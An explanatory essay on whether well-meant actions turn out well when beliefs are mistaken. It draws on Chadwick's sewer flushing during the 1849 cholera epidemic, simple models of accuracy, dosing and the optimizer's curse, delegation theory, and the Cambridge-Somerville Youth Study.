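# Whether Good Intentions Lead to Good Outcomes When Beliefs About the World Are Mistaken

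## What does it mean to intend well and be mistaken?

People who mean to help others have to act on beliefs about what will help, and some of those beliefs are false. For centuries doctors bled patients with fevers because they thought bleeding would cure them. The result depends both on what the person is trying to do and on whether they are right about how the world works. Philosophers have asked whether such acts are wrong and whether the people who do them deserve blame. Economists and historians have asked how often good intentions lead to good results.

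In mid-nineteenth-century London, sewer policy based on a false theory of disease first helped worsen an epidemic and later helped end such epidemics.

### Chadwick and the sewers

Edwin Chadwick (1800–1890) was a lawyer and the most influential British health reformer of his century. He believed in the miasma theory, which held that most disease comes from breathing air fouled by sewage, corpses or other rotting matter. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001) describes this as the prevailing belief of the medical profession for much of the century. Chadwick put it more bluntly than most when he said "All smell is disease" (quoted on a San José State University page).

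By late 1847 Chadwick was the leading figure on a new Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, which covered all of London except the City, the old square mile at the centre. Years of deposit had built up in the sewers. Workers used to clear it by digging a hole in the street, hauling the deposit up in tubs and carting it off at night. The commission flushed it out instead. Men raked the deposit loose, shut a gate so that water built up behind it, then opened the gate to let the water sweep everything to the outlet. According to the journalist Henry Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* (1851), flushing cost eight pence a cubic yard, against seven shillings (84 pence) by cart.

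Thomas Lovick, an assistant surveyor to the commission, set out the results in his *Report of Mr Lovick, Assistant Surveyor, on flushing operations*, dated 8 February 1849. According to a surveyor's figures from that month, quoted in Allen's *Cleansing the City* (2008), the men had flushed over 290 miles of sewer and removed about 79,483 cubic yards of deposit, nearly all of which went into the Thames.

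Much of London drank from the Thames, and cholera returned to the city in the autumn of 1848. Cholera is a bacterial infection of the gut that people catch mostly by swallowing water containing the excrement of the sick. Picard (2005), in *Victorian London*, counts 4,000 deaths in August 1849 and over 6,500 in September.

Chadwick knew the sewage was going into the river, but he badly misjudged how that harm compared with the harm of keeping filth in crowded districts. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) quotes his remark that the river's pollution was "of almost inappreciable" magnitude beside the ill-health the filth caused in those districts.

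### How much harm did the flushing do?

Lemon's *Cholera in Westminster*, the harshest account of Chadwick's decision, cannot be right that fourteen thousand people died as a result of it, because that is roughly the number of Londoners who died in the whole epidemic, from every source of infection. A history in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection puts the toll at 14,601 in London and 72,180 in England and Wales, so about four deaths in five happened outside London, where Chadwick's commission had no sewers to flush. Not all Londoners drank from the Thames, either. *Parish pump to private pipes*, a history of the city's water supply, lists the river Lea and shallow wells among the main sources, and cholera killed people who used those too.

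The amount flushed also looks smaller beside the sewage the river was already receiving. By February 1849 the men had cleared 79,483 cubic yards, or about 2.1 million cubic feet. Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor* puts the ordinary flow of sewage into the Thames at 9.5 million cubic feet a day, so the total cleared was less than a quarter of one day's flow by volume. The comparison is rough because sewage is mostly water and the deposit was mostly solid. However, the official report that Mayhew reprints attributes about two-thirds of the deposit to street mud, ashes and similar refuse rather than excrement. The men had also removed all of it months before the deaths peaked, although the work continued after that, and the contracts that Mayhew lists covered some 65 miles of sewer a week.

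The slower switch from cesspits to sewers probably mattered more. Davenport and colleagues explain that before 1815 householders were not allowed to connect their drains to the sewers, and excrement went into cesspits that men emptied. After the authorities lifted the ban, households with piped water put in flush toilets, which emptied through the sewers into the river. The tide then carried the sewage back upstream, sometimes past the points where the water companies drew their supply. In the 1840s drainage into the sewers became compulsory, and more than 30,000 cesspits disappeared within six years. Chadwick and his fellow reformers wanted this change but did not start it.

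None of that shows the flushing was harmless. According to the registration figures, cholera killed 205 of every 10,000 people in Rotherhithe in 1849, compared with 62 in London as a whole and 8 in Hampstead. People in Rotherhithe drank from the lower Thames and from tidal ditches. Poverty and crowding explain some of the gap, but fouled water explains a good part of it, and the flushing fouled the water further. Picard writes of cholera that Chadwick "had unwittingly made its fatal path easier", which fits the evidence much better than Lemon's version. We can't tell from these accounts how much easier he made it.

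London would probably have let its sewage into the river even without Chadwick. The City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Port of London* (1969) includes a short history of John Simon, the City's medical officer, whose district lay outside Chadwick's commission. In the summer of 1849 Simon too insisted that the sewers be "incessantly flushed" into the river, and the history states plainly that this made the epidemic worse. The public complained of too little flushing. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a member told the Commons on 12 July 1849 that people near Ludgate Hill were dying and that the drains were believed not to have been scoured out.

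The same theory later did some good. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of the Thames made parts of the Palace of Westminster uninhabitable, and Parliament finally let the engineer Joseph Bazalgette build large sewers that caught the sewage before it reached the river in central London and carried it to outfalls downstream. The legislators wanted to be rid of the smell and the diseases they thought it carried, but they also moved the sewage away from the drinking water. Halliday notes that London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck an area that the new system did not yet protect. The sewers helped, but they should not get all the credit, because after 1857 the water companies also had to filter their river water and draw it from above the reach of the tide.

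The summer of 1858 was, incidentally, a fair test of the miasma theory. The smell had never been worse, and no epidemic came.

### Intention, motive and world model

An *intention* is what an agent is trying to bring about, and a good intention aims at what benefits others or is right. Chadwick intended to reduce disease, as his conduct during the epidemic indicates. On 15 September 1849 he signed a General Board of Health order that required officials in Bethnal Green to appoint two inspectors to work full time removing filth and other nuisances.

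A *motive* is the agent's reason for wanting that result, and it is usually harder to establish. According to Paneth (1998), sanitary reformers argued that cleaning up the towns was in the nation's economic self-interest. A person could therefore support better drains out of pity for the poor, to save public money, or from a mixture of motives that the person could not have separated. A good intention does not need a noble motive, since a surgeon who operates only for the fee still intends the patient to recover.

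A *world model* is an agent's set of beliefs about how things are and what its actions would cause. In Chadwick's model, filth produced smells and smells produced disease, so moving filth from houses to the river would save lives. The model was partly right. Excrement in crowded housing was dangerous, and according to the City's history, Simon's clearances helped reduce the spread of cholera by contact. But Chadwick was wrong about the main route by which the disease spread, and that route determined whether the river was a safe place to put sewage. The *outcome* is what followed, which in this case was cleaner streets, a dirtier river and an unknown number of extra deaths.

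Chadwick made a *factual mistake*, a false belief about how things are or what an action will do. A *moral mistake* is a false belief about what is good, right or permissible. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the deliberately silly example of someone who sincerely believes that one ought never to be kind to anybody under eleven, a belief that more information about children would not obviously correct.

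One way to tell a factual mistake from a moral one is to ask what the agent would do after learning the facts. If Chadwick had become convinced that cholera travelled in water, he would presumably have looked for somewhere else to put the sewage, since he wanted fewer people to die. An official who already knew this, and flushed the sewage into the river anyway because he thought deaths in Rotherhithe did not matter, would be making a moral mistake. Real cases can be harder to sort. Chadwick was comparing how much sickness each course would cause, and he estimated wrongly, but his remark about the river can sound like a judgement about how much a clean river is worth.

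### Error and bad luck

Acting on mistaken beliefs is different from having bad luck. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills one person in a thousand and saves most of the others, and this patient dies. The doctor's beliefs were accurate and the decision was sound. A colleague who knew everything knowable about the drug would have recommended it too.

Suppose instead that the doctor believes the risk is one in a thousand when it is really one in two. If the patient dies, this doctor may feel just as unlucky, but anyone who knew the true rate could have foreseen the danger. Over a thousand patients, the first doctor should expect about one death and the second about five hundred. Luck tends to even out over many attempts, while an uncorrected error keeps skewing the results in the same direction, as when London's flushing crews repeated theirs every week.

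So the harm from the flushing came mainly from error, provided that a better-informed person could have predicted it. By the end of the summer of 1849, at least one person could have: John Snow, a London doctor. In August or September he published his pamphlet *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, in which he reasoned that cholera attacks the gut first, so its cause must enter by the mouth, in traces of the excretions of the sick. In October he told the Westminster Medical Society of cases in which drinking water had spread the disease. On his account, pouring an infected city's sewage into its water supply was about the worst thing anyone could do with it. Other people had clues too. Picard notes that Bethlehem Hospital in Lambeth, which drew its water from a deep well, had 700 inmates and no cases of cholera.

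Still, Snow's pamphlet came out months after Lovick had reported on the flushing, and it relied mostly on individual cases and analogy. Figures that should have settled the question came in 1854. Two companies sold water in the same parts of South London, and one of them, the Lambeth Company, had moved its intake in 1852 to a stretch of the river above London's sewage. Over fourteen weeks, by the count in the Wellcome Library collection, cholera killed 26 people in every 10,000 in houses with Lambeth water and 153 in every 10,000 in houses with water from the Southwark Company. Harm can therefore be more or less predictable to someone better informed. Hardly anyone could have predicted this harm in February 1849. Snow could have by that autumn, and a few years later anyone willing to read the figures could have too.

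### The four combinations

Intentions can be good or bad and beliefs can be accurate or mistaken, which gives four combinations. The Philosophers' Magazine describes several cases involving a baby, an adult and a piece of candy that may contain a deadly poison. These cases cover all four combinations if we add one in which the adult spots the poison and takes the candy away.

| | Accurate belief | Mistaken belief |
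|---|---|---|
| **Good intention** | The adult knows that the candy is poisoned and takes it away. The child is safe. | The adult thinks that the candy is harmless and lets the baby enjoy it. The child dies. |
| **Bad intention** | The adult knows that the candy is harmless and throws it in the dirt for fun. The child loses a treat. | The adult throws the candy in the dirt for fun, with no idea that it is poisoned. The child lives. |

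People tend to overlook cases in which bad intentions lead to good outcomes. A selfish act can save a life, though the person who did it deserves no thanks. More often, an ill-meaning person's mistake just makes the act harmless, as when a would-be poisoner stirs sugar into a rival's tea, believing it is arsenic. Better knowledge makes people more effective at whatever they are trying to do, so it is fortunate that the poisoner was mistaken.

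Cases in the same box of the grid can still have different outcomes, though. Bazalgette's sewers and Chadwick's flushing did, even though a good intention and a mistaken theory lay behind both. People can also judge cases in the same box differently. Suppose that the candy had a label reading "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" and the kindly adult saw it but failed to realize that the candy would harm the child. The intention, the false belief and the child's death are the same as before, yet most people would judge this adult more severely.

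### Three questions

Much of the confusion about cases like Chadwick's comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is how well people's intentions predict what will happen. Chadwick's predicted very little. Someone who knew only that he wanted less cholera could not have said whether deaths would rise or fall. Knowing that he believed in miasma would not have been enough either, because both the flushing and the later sewers followed from that belief. Their effects differed because the pipes ended in different places, and a forecaster would have had to know why that mattered.

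We can also ask whether the act was right or wrong. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that an act can be wrong relative to the facts, to the available evidence or to the agent's own beliefs. Flushing sewage into a river that people drank from was wrong relative to the facts, as carts could have removed it instead at ten times the price. It was right relative to Chadwick's beliefs. Whether it was right relative to the evidence of early 1849 is harder to say, because most of the medical profession agreed with him.

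Judging Chadwick's act wrong does not settle whether he was to blame for it. In his favour, he believed what most doctors believed, and Simon, a careful man working independently, gave the same order. However, Paneth reports that contemporaries found Chadwick arrogant and uncompromising, and he kept to the miasma theory for the rest of his life. That obstinacy looks bad after 1854, but it could do less harm by then because Parliament dismissed him and the rest of the Board of Health on 31 July of that year. His blame depends largely on whether his ignorance was itself his fault, which philosophers discuss as culpable ignorance. Whether the number of deaths should count against him at all is part of the problem of moral luck.

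The most plausible view is that Chadwick did the wrong thing in February 1849, given the facts, but was mostly not to blame for it. If he had seen Snow's 1854 figures and dismissed them, the sewage sent into the river would have killed the same people, but he would have been far more to blame.

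## How far do intentions predict results when knowledge is poor?

In 2012 the philosopher Roger Crisp asked readers of an Oxford ethics blog to compare two worlds. In one, somebody causes real suffering to an innocent being by accident and without negligence. In the other, many people try to cause far worse suffering but always fail, perhaps because they are incompetent or deluded. Crisp thought the first world was worse, even though the second contains much more wrongdoing, because nobody in the second gets hurt.

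One commenter accepted that good intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, but said they still matter in practice. For example, a dying person is much more likely to have a painless and dignified death if their partner wants that for them than if their partner wants to inherit quickly. The commenter thought intentions are a decent guide to what will happen, as long as the person is also competent. Crisp replied that bad intentions often lead to bad results, and that this is the main reason to criticise them.

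So the two disagreed less than it first seemed. Both thought intentions predict results to some extent, but neither said how strongly, or how much competence this requires. We can use a very simple model to answer both questions.

### Two options

Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one of which will turn out well and the other badly. A benevolent agent wants the good one and a malevolent agent wants the bad one. Both have the same *accuracy*, *p*, which is the probability of correctly judging which option is better. The benevolent agent therefore picks the good option with probability *p*, and the malevolent agent picks it by mistake with probability 1 − *p*.

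| Accuracy (*p*) | Good results per 100 benevolent agents | Good results per 100 malevolent agents | Correlation between intention and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | −0.4 |

The correlation in the last column is 2*p* − 1. This follows from scoring a good intention or result as +1 and a bad one as −1. With equal numbers of well-intentioned and ill-intentioned agents, both scores average zero, and the correlation is the average of intention times result. That product is +1 when the two match, which happens with probability *p*, and −1 when they don't, so its average is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.

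When *p* is 0.5, intentions don't predict results, and when it is lower, people usually get the opposite of what they intend. For example, a patient whose doctors are right three times in ten would do better with equally mistaken doctors who wanted the patient to die, because their mistakes would help the patient seven times in ten.

Most everyday situations belong near the top of the table. Another of Crisp's commenters pointed out that if drivers pass a pedestrian a million times, perhaps one pedestrian dies by accident, while a million deliberate attempts to run someone down would kill a great many people. Intention predicts the result extremely well in this case because everyone knows that hitting a person with a car can kill them.

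Benevolent and malevolent agents may differ in accuracy. If the benevolent are right with probability *p* and the malevolent with probability *q*, the gap between their rates of good results is *p* + *q* − 1. When the benevolent are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.5 if the malevolent are right 90% of the time, but only 0.1 if the malevolent are guessing and so right half the time. In Crisp's second world *q* is zero, so the malevolent always produce good results and the benevolent can at best match them.

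The correlation also depends on how many people mean well. If nine in ten do, an accuracy of 0.9 gives a correlation of about 0.62 instead of 0.8, because intentions vary less. If everyone means well, as may be nearly true of the staff of a children's hospital, intentions can't explain any of the differences in results.

### What pushes accuracy below one half

Coin-flipping gives an accuracy of 0.5, so plain ignorance can't push *p* any lower. Something has to make the worse option look better.

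Suppose the good option is 1 unit better than the bad one, and the agent estimates the difference with random error that is equally likely to favour either option. However large that error is, the agent will be right at least slightly more often than wrong. If a false theory then shifts the estimate 2 units towards the bad option, that option will look 1 unit better on average, and the agent will usually choose it. In general, *p* falls below one half when a consistent bias favours the worse option and is larger than the real difference between the options.

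When the agent's theory points to the wrong choice, more careful measurement makes the agent less likely to choose correctly. In this example, the agent is right about 40% of the time when chance error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. If better measurement cuts the standard deviation to 1, the agent is right only 16% of the time, because chance errors are less likely to offset the mistake in the theory. Chadwick's surveyors could measure deposit to the cubic yard, but such measurements gave no evidence about whether cholera travelled in water.

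Bias can also come from sources other than a false theory. Someone who profits from the bad option may control the evidence, or a habit that works in one place may fail in another. For example, a visitor from Paris may look left before stepping off a kerb in London, where the nearest traffic comes from the right.

On the other hand, many errors do no harm to a choice. Only the difference between the options matters, so an error that adds the same amount to each option's estimated value doesn't change which one looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the example of a company comparing ways to develop an oil field, where every plan relies on the same estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the best plan may well still rank first. The error matters a great deal, however, if the company is deciding whether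 to drill at all. Similarly, a nurse who believes that smells cause fever will still prefer a clean ward to a filthy one. People can therefore be wrong about nearly everything and still choose well if their errors don't change which option looks best, but a single error that does change it can lead even a well-informed person to choose badly.

A person's accuracy therefore varies with the choice they face. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the best option half the time when neighbouring options are 0.4 apart, 73% of the time when they are 1 apart, and 92% when they are 2 apart. This is somewhat reassuring, since mistakes are most common when the options are close together and a wrong pick loses little value. Biased estimates don't offer the same reassurance, because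 they can rank a terrible option first.

### When the size of the mistake matters

The formula 2*p* − 1 depends only on how often the agent is right. An agent who is right nine times in ten, gaining 1 unit each time, but loses 20 units when wrong does harm on average, despite a correlation of 0.8. Many decisions are also about how much to do, and aren't simply right or wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, a doctor must choose a dose for a patient. The right dose varies from patient to patient around a known average, with a variance of 4, so a typical patient needs about 2 units more or less than the average. The harm from a wrong dose is the square of its distance from the right one.

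| Who chooses the dose | Average cost |
|---|---|
| A doctor who gives every patient the average dose | 4 |
| A well-meaning doctor with poor estimates (error variance 9) who trusts them fully | 9 |
| The same doctor, discounting the estimates correctly | about 2.8 |
| An expert with good estimates (error variance 1), discounted correctly, who aims 2 units too high | 4.8 |

Discounting means moving only part of the way from the average to the estimate. If an estimate lies far above the average, the patient may be unusual, but the estimate is more likely to be wrong, because errors here vary more than patients do. The correct weight is the variance among patients divided by the total variance, 4/(4 + 9), or about 0.31. If the doctor's estimate is 6 units above the average, she should give about 1.8 units above it. The remaining mean squared error includes about 0.85 from her errors in estimation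 and about 1.9 from real variation among patients that she misses.

The expert should use a weight of 4/5, which would give an average squared error of only 0.8. But the expert aims 2 units too high, perhaps because the manufacturer pays the expert by the unit, which adds 2 squared, or 4.

The well-meaning doctor is equally kind and has the same information in both of her rows. The only difference is whether she allows for how poor her estimates are. The harm to her patients is 2.8 if she does and 9 if she doesn't. In the second case, they would be better off with the doctor who never looks at them and gives everyone the average dose, or even with the expert who overdoses them for money. *Unrecognised error*, meaning error that an agent doesn't allow for when choosing, is therefore more dangerous than ignorance. It leads the doctor to move confidently away from a dose that suits most people,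 usually to a worse one.

Overconfidence can do damage even when the well-meaning doctor doesn't fully trust her estimates. If she thinks they are as good as the expert's, she gives them a weight of 0.8 and her average squared error is about 5.9. If she thinks her error variance is 4 when it is 9, she gives them a weight of 0.5 and her average squared error is 3.25, which is still better than giving everyone the average dose. In this example, she can give her estimates up to twice the correct weight before she would do better to ignore them.

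This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the doctor's errors vary more than the right dose does among her patients. If the right dose had a variance of 20, giving every patient the average dose would produce a mean squared error of 20, while trusting her poor estimates completely would produce one of 9. She would then do much better by acting on her estimates than by ignoring them.

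In the example, everyone also knows an average they can fall back on. That assumption is reasonable for an old drug, but not for a new one or for a policy that no country has tried. If the supposed average were 3 units off, giving it to everyone would result in a loss of 13.

The four choices keep the same order if harm rises in proportion to the distance rather than to its square, provided the errors and the patients' needs follow a bell curve. But the gaps between them shrink. The harm is 1.3 for the discounting doctor, 1.6 for the average dose, 2.0 for the expert and 2.4 for the overconfident doctor.

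Finally, the expert in this example is greedy but not hostile. An expert who aimed 1 unit off target would score 1.8 on the original squared measure, where lower is better, and beat everyone else in the table. At 5 units off, the score would be 25.8, so a hostile expert, such as a poisoner, would do worse than any of the well-meaning but ignorant people in the example. Intentions therefore still matter a great deal when they are bad enough.

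### The optimizer's curse

Conscientious people tend to compare many options before picking the best, and this process introduces its own error, which Smith and Winkler named the *optimizer's curse*. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a charity compares ten programmes, none of which has any effect. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, so some programmes look beneficial and others harmful. The charity picks the one that looks best. That programme's estimated value will average 1.54 units, but it will deliver nothing. With three programmes, the average gap between estimate and result is 0.85 units, and with four it is 1.03.

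The charity picks the winner partly because the error in its estimate happens to favor it. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares this to taking the best grade from a number of exams, and gives a short proof that the effect holds generally. The chosen option must look at least as good as the truly best option, but it can't have a higher true value. So the overestimate for the chosen option is at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best one, and that error averages zero. The average disappointment therefore can't be negative, and in practice it is usually positive.

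This can turn a harmless error into a decision to spend money. Suppose the charity funds any programme that seems worth more than 1 unit. If it examines one worthless programme, it will fund it about 16% of the time. If it examines ten worthless programmes and considers only the one that looks best, it will fund that one about 82% of the time, and the chance keeps rising as it examines more.

The curse weakens when some options really are much better than others, because the best one is then usually chosen on its merits. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted an error in their simulation. For three options spaced 1 unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first published. Their percentages for picking the right option were correct.

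Errors that all the options share also reduce the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and the agent is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time, and the agent picks it. If both options always have the same error, the chosen option looks too good only half the time, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

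Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same discounting that helped the doctor: combine each estimate with what the agent would have expected beforehand. If the estimates are all equally noisy and the prior expectations are the same, this doesn't change which option comes first. It does lower the value the agent expects from that option, which matters when the agent could also do nothing. If some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking itself can change. Suppose a charity is choosing between two programmes of a type that is worth zero on average, with a variance of 1. The first looks worth 3 units on a rough estimate with error variance 4, and the second looks worth 1.5 on a careful estimate with error variance 0.25. After discounting, they are worth 0.6 and 1.2, so the charity should choose the second, even though its original estimate was half as large.

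Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities for this calculation would come from. The doctor knew how much her patients varied and how large her errors were, but a charity working in a new field may know neither. Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it. This requires no probabilities, but someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable and which errors to guard against.

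### An ally or an expert?

People can't make every decision themselves, so they also have to choose whom to trust. Economists and political scientists study this as delegation, in which a *principal*, such as a legislature or a company owner, hands a decision to an *agent*. In the classical version, which goes back to Bengt Holmström in 1977, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different (Ball and Gao, 2023).

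The best-known result in this field is the *ally principle*, which holds that a principal should choose the agent whose goals are closest to the principal's own. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, points out that the principle works when the candidates are otherwise alike but fails when they differ in ability or aren't fully informed. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, analyse the trade-off a leader may then face between an adviser who shares the leader's views and one who knows more.

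In the dosing example, a patient can't choose between the well-meaning doctor and the biased expert from their goals and knowledge alone. The patient also needs to know whether the well-meaning doctor is aware of her own limits. The patient should prefer this doctor if the doctor discounts her own estimates (2.8 against 4.8), and the expert if she doesn't (4.8 against 9).

Sasso and Scott Ashworth study this kind of ally in *Delegation to an Overconfident Expert*. In their model, a legislator and an expert want the same results, but the expert overrates her own information. Both adjust her findings towards the middle of the range, but she adjusts them too little, so they disagree little about ordinary findings and a lot about extreme ones. Sasso and Ashworth show that the legislator gains nothing by paying her to choose differently, and does best by letting her choose freely within a set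 range and forbidding anything more extreme.

The same approach works on the overconfident doctor. If she must stay within 1 unit of the average dose, her loss falls from 9 to about 3.1 (again assuming bell curves), which is close to what perfect discounting would achieve. The limit also reduces the greedy expert's loss, from 4.8 to about 3.3, so it is useful to a principal who can't tell which of the two they are dealing with.

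Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) describe a stranger exception to the ally principle in *Optimally Biased Expertise*. A president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, and the minister can find out which one it is by doing research. Suppose he thinks the research is worth the effort only if it raises his chance of choosing correctly by more than 20 percentage points. If the president is 90% sure of the answer and appoints someone equally sure, that minister expects to gain only 10 points, so he won't do the research. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects to gain 50 points, so he will do it and choose the right policy. In their fuller model, where agents can choose what to look into, a minister's starting opinion also affects what he learns. The president then does best with someone who leans her way but is less sure than she is.

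Jo finds another exception inside organisations. Suppose a legislature wants a policy at 0 on some scale, and the permanent staff of an agency want it at 5. The staff draft the policy, and the head of the agency will go to the trouble of overruling them only if the draft is more than 2 units from what the head wants. If the legislature appoints a head who shares its views exactly, the staff will draft a policy at 2 and the head will let it stand. To get a policy at 0, the legislature has to appoint a head who wants −2.

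Such results depend heavily on the details of the model. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that limiting the number of possible situations can alone make the ally principle fail, and can make a principal prefer an amateur. Tests on real governments have also been largely inconclusive. According to Jo, researchers have no good measure of what agencies want, so they usually look at whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. One study of major acts of Congress after the Second World War found that they do, but another of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 found no such link. Neither study examined whether delegating to allies produced better policies.

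How closely an agent's goals must match the principal's depends on how much the principal delegates. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when people should delegate decisions to AI systems, though their mathematics applies to any agent. They prove that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent with almost exactly the same values, and must also trust its judgement. For a particular kind of decision, an agent with rather different values can be the better choice if it knows sufficiently more than the principal or has options the principal lacks.

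Even then, the better-informed person isn't always the better one to decide. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but his own interests lead him to value every opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice gets an average of about 1.92 if Bob decides, so she should keep the decision. If Bob sometimes undervalued opened boxes by 1 instead of 3, she would get about 2.17 and should let him decide. She still shouldn't put him in charge of everything. Similarly, a patient can sensibly let a surgeon who is too fond of operating set a broken leg, but ask someone else whether a sore back needs surgery.

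## What happened when well-meant programmes were tested?

People who run a programme can see how participants fared, but not how the same people would have fared without it. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning people at random to receive the programme or not. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so if one later does much better than the other, the programme is the likely reason.

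### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a doctor and professor of social ethics at Harvard, set up a project to keep boys out of crime in the poorer parts of Cambridge and Somerville, near Boston. He thought boys would turn out well if they each had a steady adult friend who also supported their family. In the radio programme *When Helping Hurts*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord says that Cabot was "quite convinced" of this but didn't have the evidence to support it. Cabot wanted to find out whether he was right, and a foundation he had created gave $500,000 for what became the first randomised trial in criminology.

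*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how boys were chosen and assigned to the programme. Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police put forward boys aged 5 to 13. About half were boys whom teachers rated as difficult and half were average, so that taking part wouldn't mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and his father's job, and used the ratings to sort 650 boys into 325 similar pairs. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get the programme. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop 72 pairs, which left 506 boys in 253 pairs.

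Each treated boy had a paid counsellor who visited about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that over half of the boys were tutored in school subjects, more than 100 got medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. Counsellors worked on family problems in about a third of cases, and they put most of the boys in touch with the Scouts, the YMCA or similar groups. The control boys got no special services.

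The early results were disappointing but not alarming. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, report that by 1948, 96 of the original 325 treated boys had appeared in court, against 92 of the controls. The only hint of a benefit was that fewer treated boys had gone to institutions for older offenders (8, against 15 controls). By 1956 the 253 remaining treated men had 315 convictions between them and the controls had 344, a difference that chance could easily explain.

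Joan McCord, who by then directed the study, followed up the men in 1975 and 1976, when they were in their forties. She traced 480 of the 506 through court, mental hospital, alcohol clinic and death records. The counts in the first three rows below come from *Is Counselling Useful?* (Ring, 1995), and the last row comes from McCord.

| Outcome | Treated men | Control men |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile criminal record | 72 of 253 | 67 of 253 |
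| Serious crime as an adult | 49 of 253 | 42 of 253 |
| Minor crime as an adult | 119 of 253 | 126 of 253 |
| Further crime, among men with at least one | 78% of 182 | 67% of 183 |

Adding the second and third rows gives 168 men in each group, so the programme seems to have made no difference to whether a man broke the law as an adult. But treated men who had offended once were more likely to offend again. Treated men also more often had symptoms of alcoholism, signs of serious mental illness and stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure. They tended to have less prestigious jobs and to like them less, and more of them died before age 35.

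By 1979 McCord had traced 98% of the men. Of the treated men, 42% had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression, compared with 32% of the controls. That difference amounts to about 25 extra men with a bad outcome.

According to Ring, about two-thirds of the treated men McCord reached thought the programme had been helpful, and most had fond memories of their counsellors. If Cabot's successors had relied on these accounts alone, they would have concluded that the programme worked. The men could honestly report that a counsellor had been good to them, but they could not know how their lives would have gone without one.

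### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The evidence of harm is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. The comparison of repeat crime leaves out men who never offended. If we count everyone, about 56% of treated men and 49% of controls committed more than one crime, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The other bad outcomes were all more common among treated men too, which is harder to attribute to chance. But these outcomes aren't independent, since a man who drinks heavily is also more likely to lose a good job, get arrested and die young.

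The groups may not have started out quite equal, either. Welsh and colleagues note that the organisers put 40 boys in the same group as a brother instead of tossing a coin, and matched eight more after the programme had begun. They also cite a comparison of 20 characteristics measured at the start. The differences were all small, but 19 of them favoured the controls. For example, 31% of the treated boys had an absent father, against 23% of the controls, but more of the controls had a father who was out of work.

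In the longest follow-up, Welsh and colleagues confirmed that 231 treated men and 215 controls had died by the end of 2017. They had lost track of 13 controls but only 5 treated men, so they compared the 235 pairs in which they knew what had happened to both men. In those pairs, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died, a ratio of 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.99 to 1.11. Among those who died, the typical treated man died at 69 and the typical control at 70.

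The researchers reasonably conclude that the earlier harm to life expectancy did not persist into old age, but the new figures don't rule out harm. At any given age, the treated men's risk of dying was an estimated 18% higher, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. Nearly everyone in both groups had also died by then, so comparing the number of deaths can't show much.

We can be fairly confident that Cabot's programme didn't prevent crime, since none of the follow-ups found that it did. It had probably done participants some harm by middle age, though perhaps not much.

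### Why might friendship have done harm?

McCord came to favour an explanation that criminologists call *deviancy training*. Boys who spend unsupervised time together may reward one another, with laughter and admiration, for breaking rules or boasting about it. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, describes how McCord traced this process to the summer camps, where much of the harm seemed concentrated. Gottfredson then looked for it in a modern after-school programme and found it. Related observations suggest that it happens most when activities are loosely organised.

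However, the counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may have sent the ones who worried them most. The control boys had no counsellor to make such a choice, so comparing campers with their matched controls isn't a fair test. McCord also gave conflicting figures for how many of the treated boys went to camp: a quarter in her 1978 paper and almost half in a later account. If camp caused the whole ten-point gap in bad outcomes and only a quarter of the boys went, it must have raised the campers' rate by about 40 points. That is a large effect to expect from a few weeks at camp, especially for boys who spent the rest of the year in much the same company.

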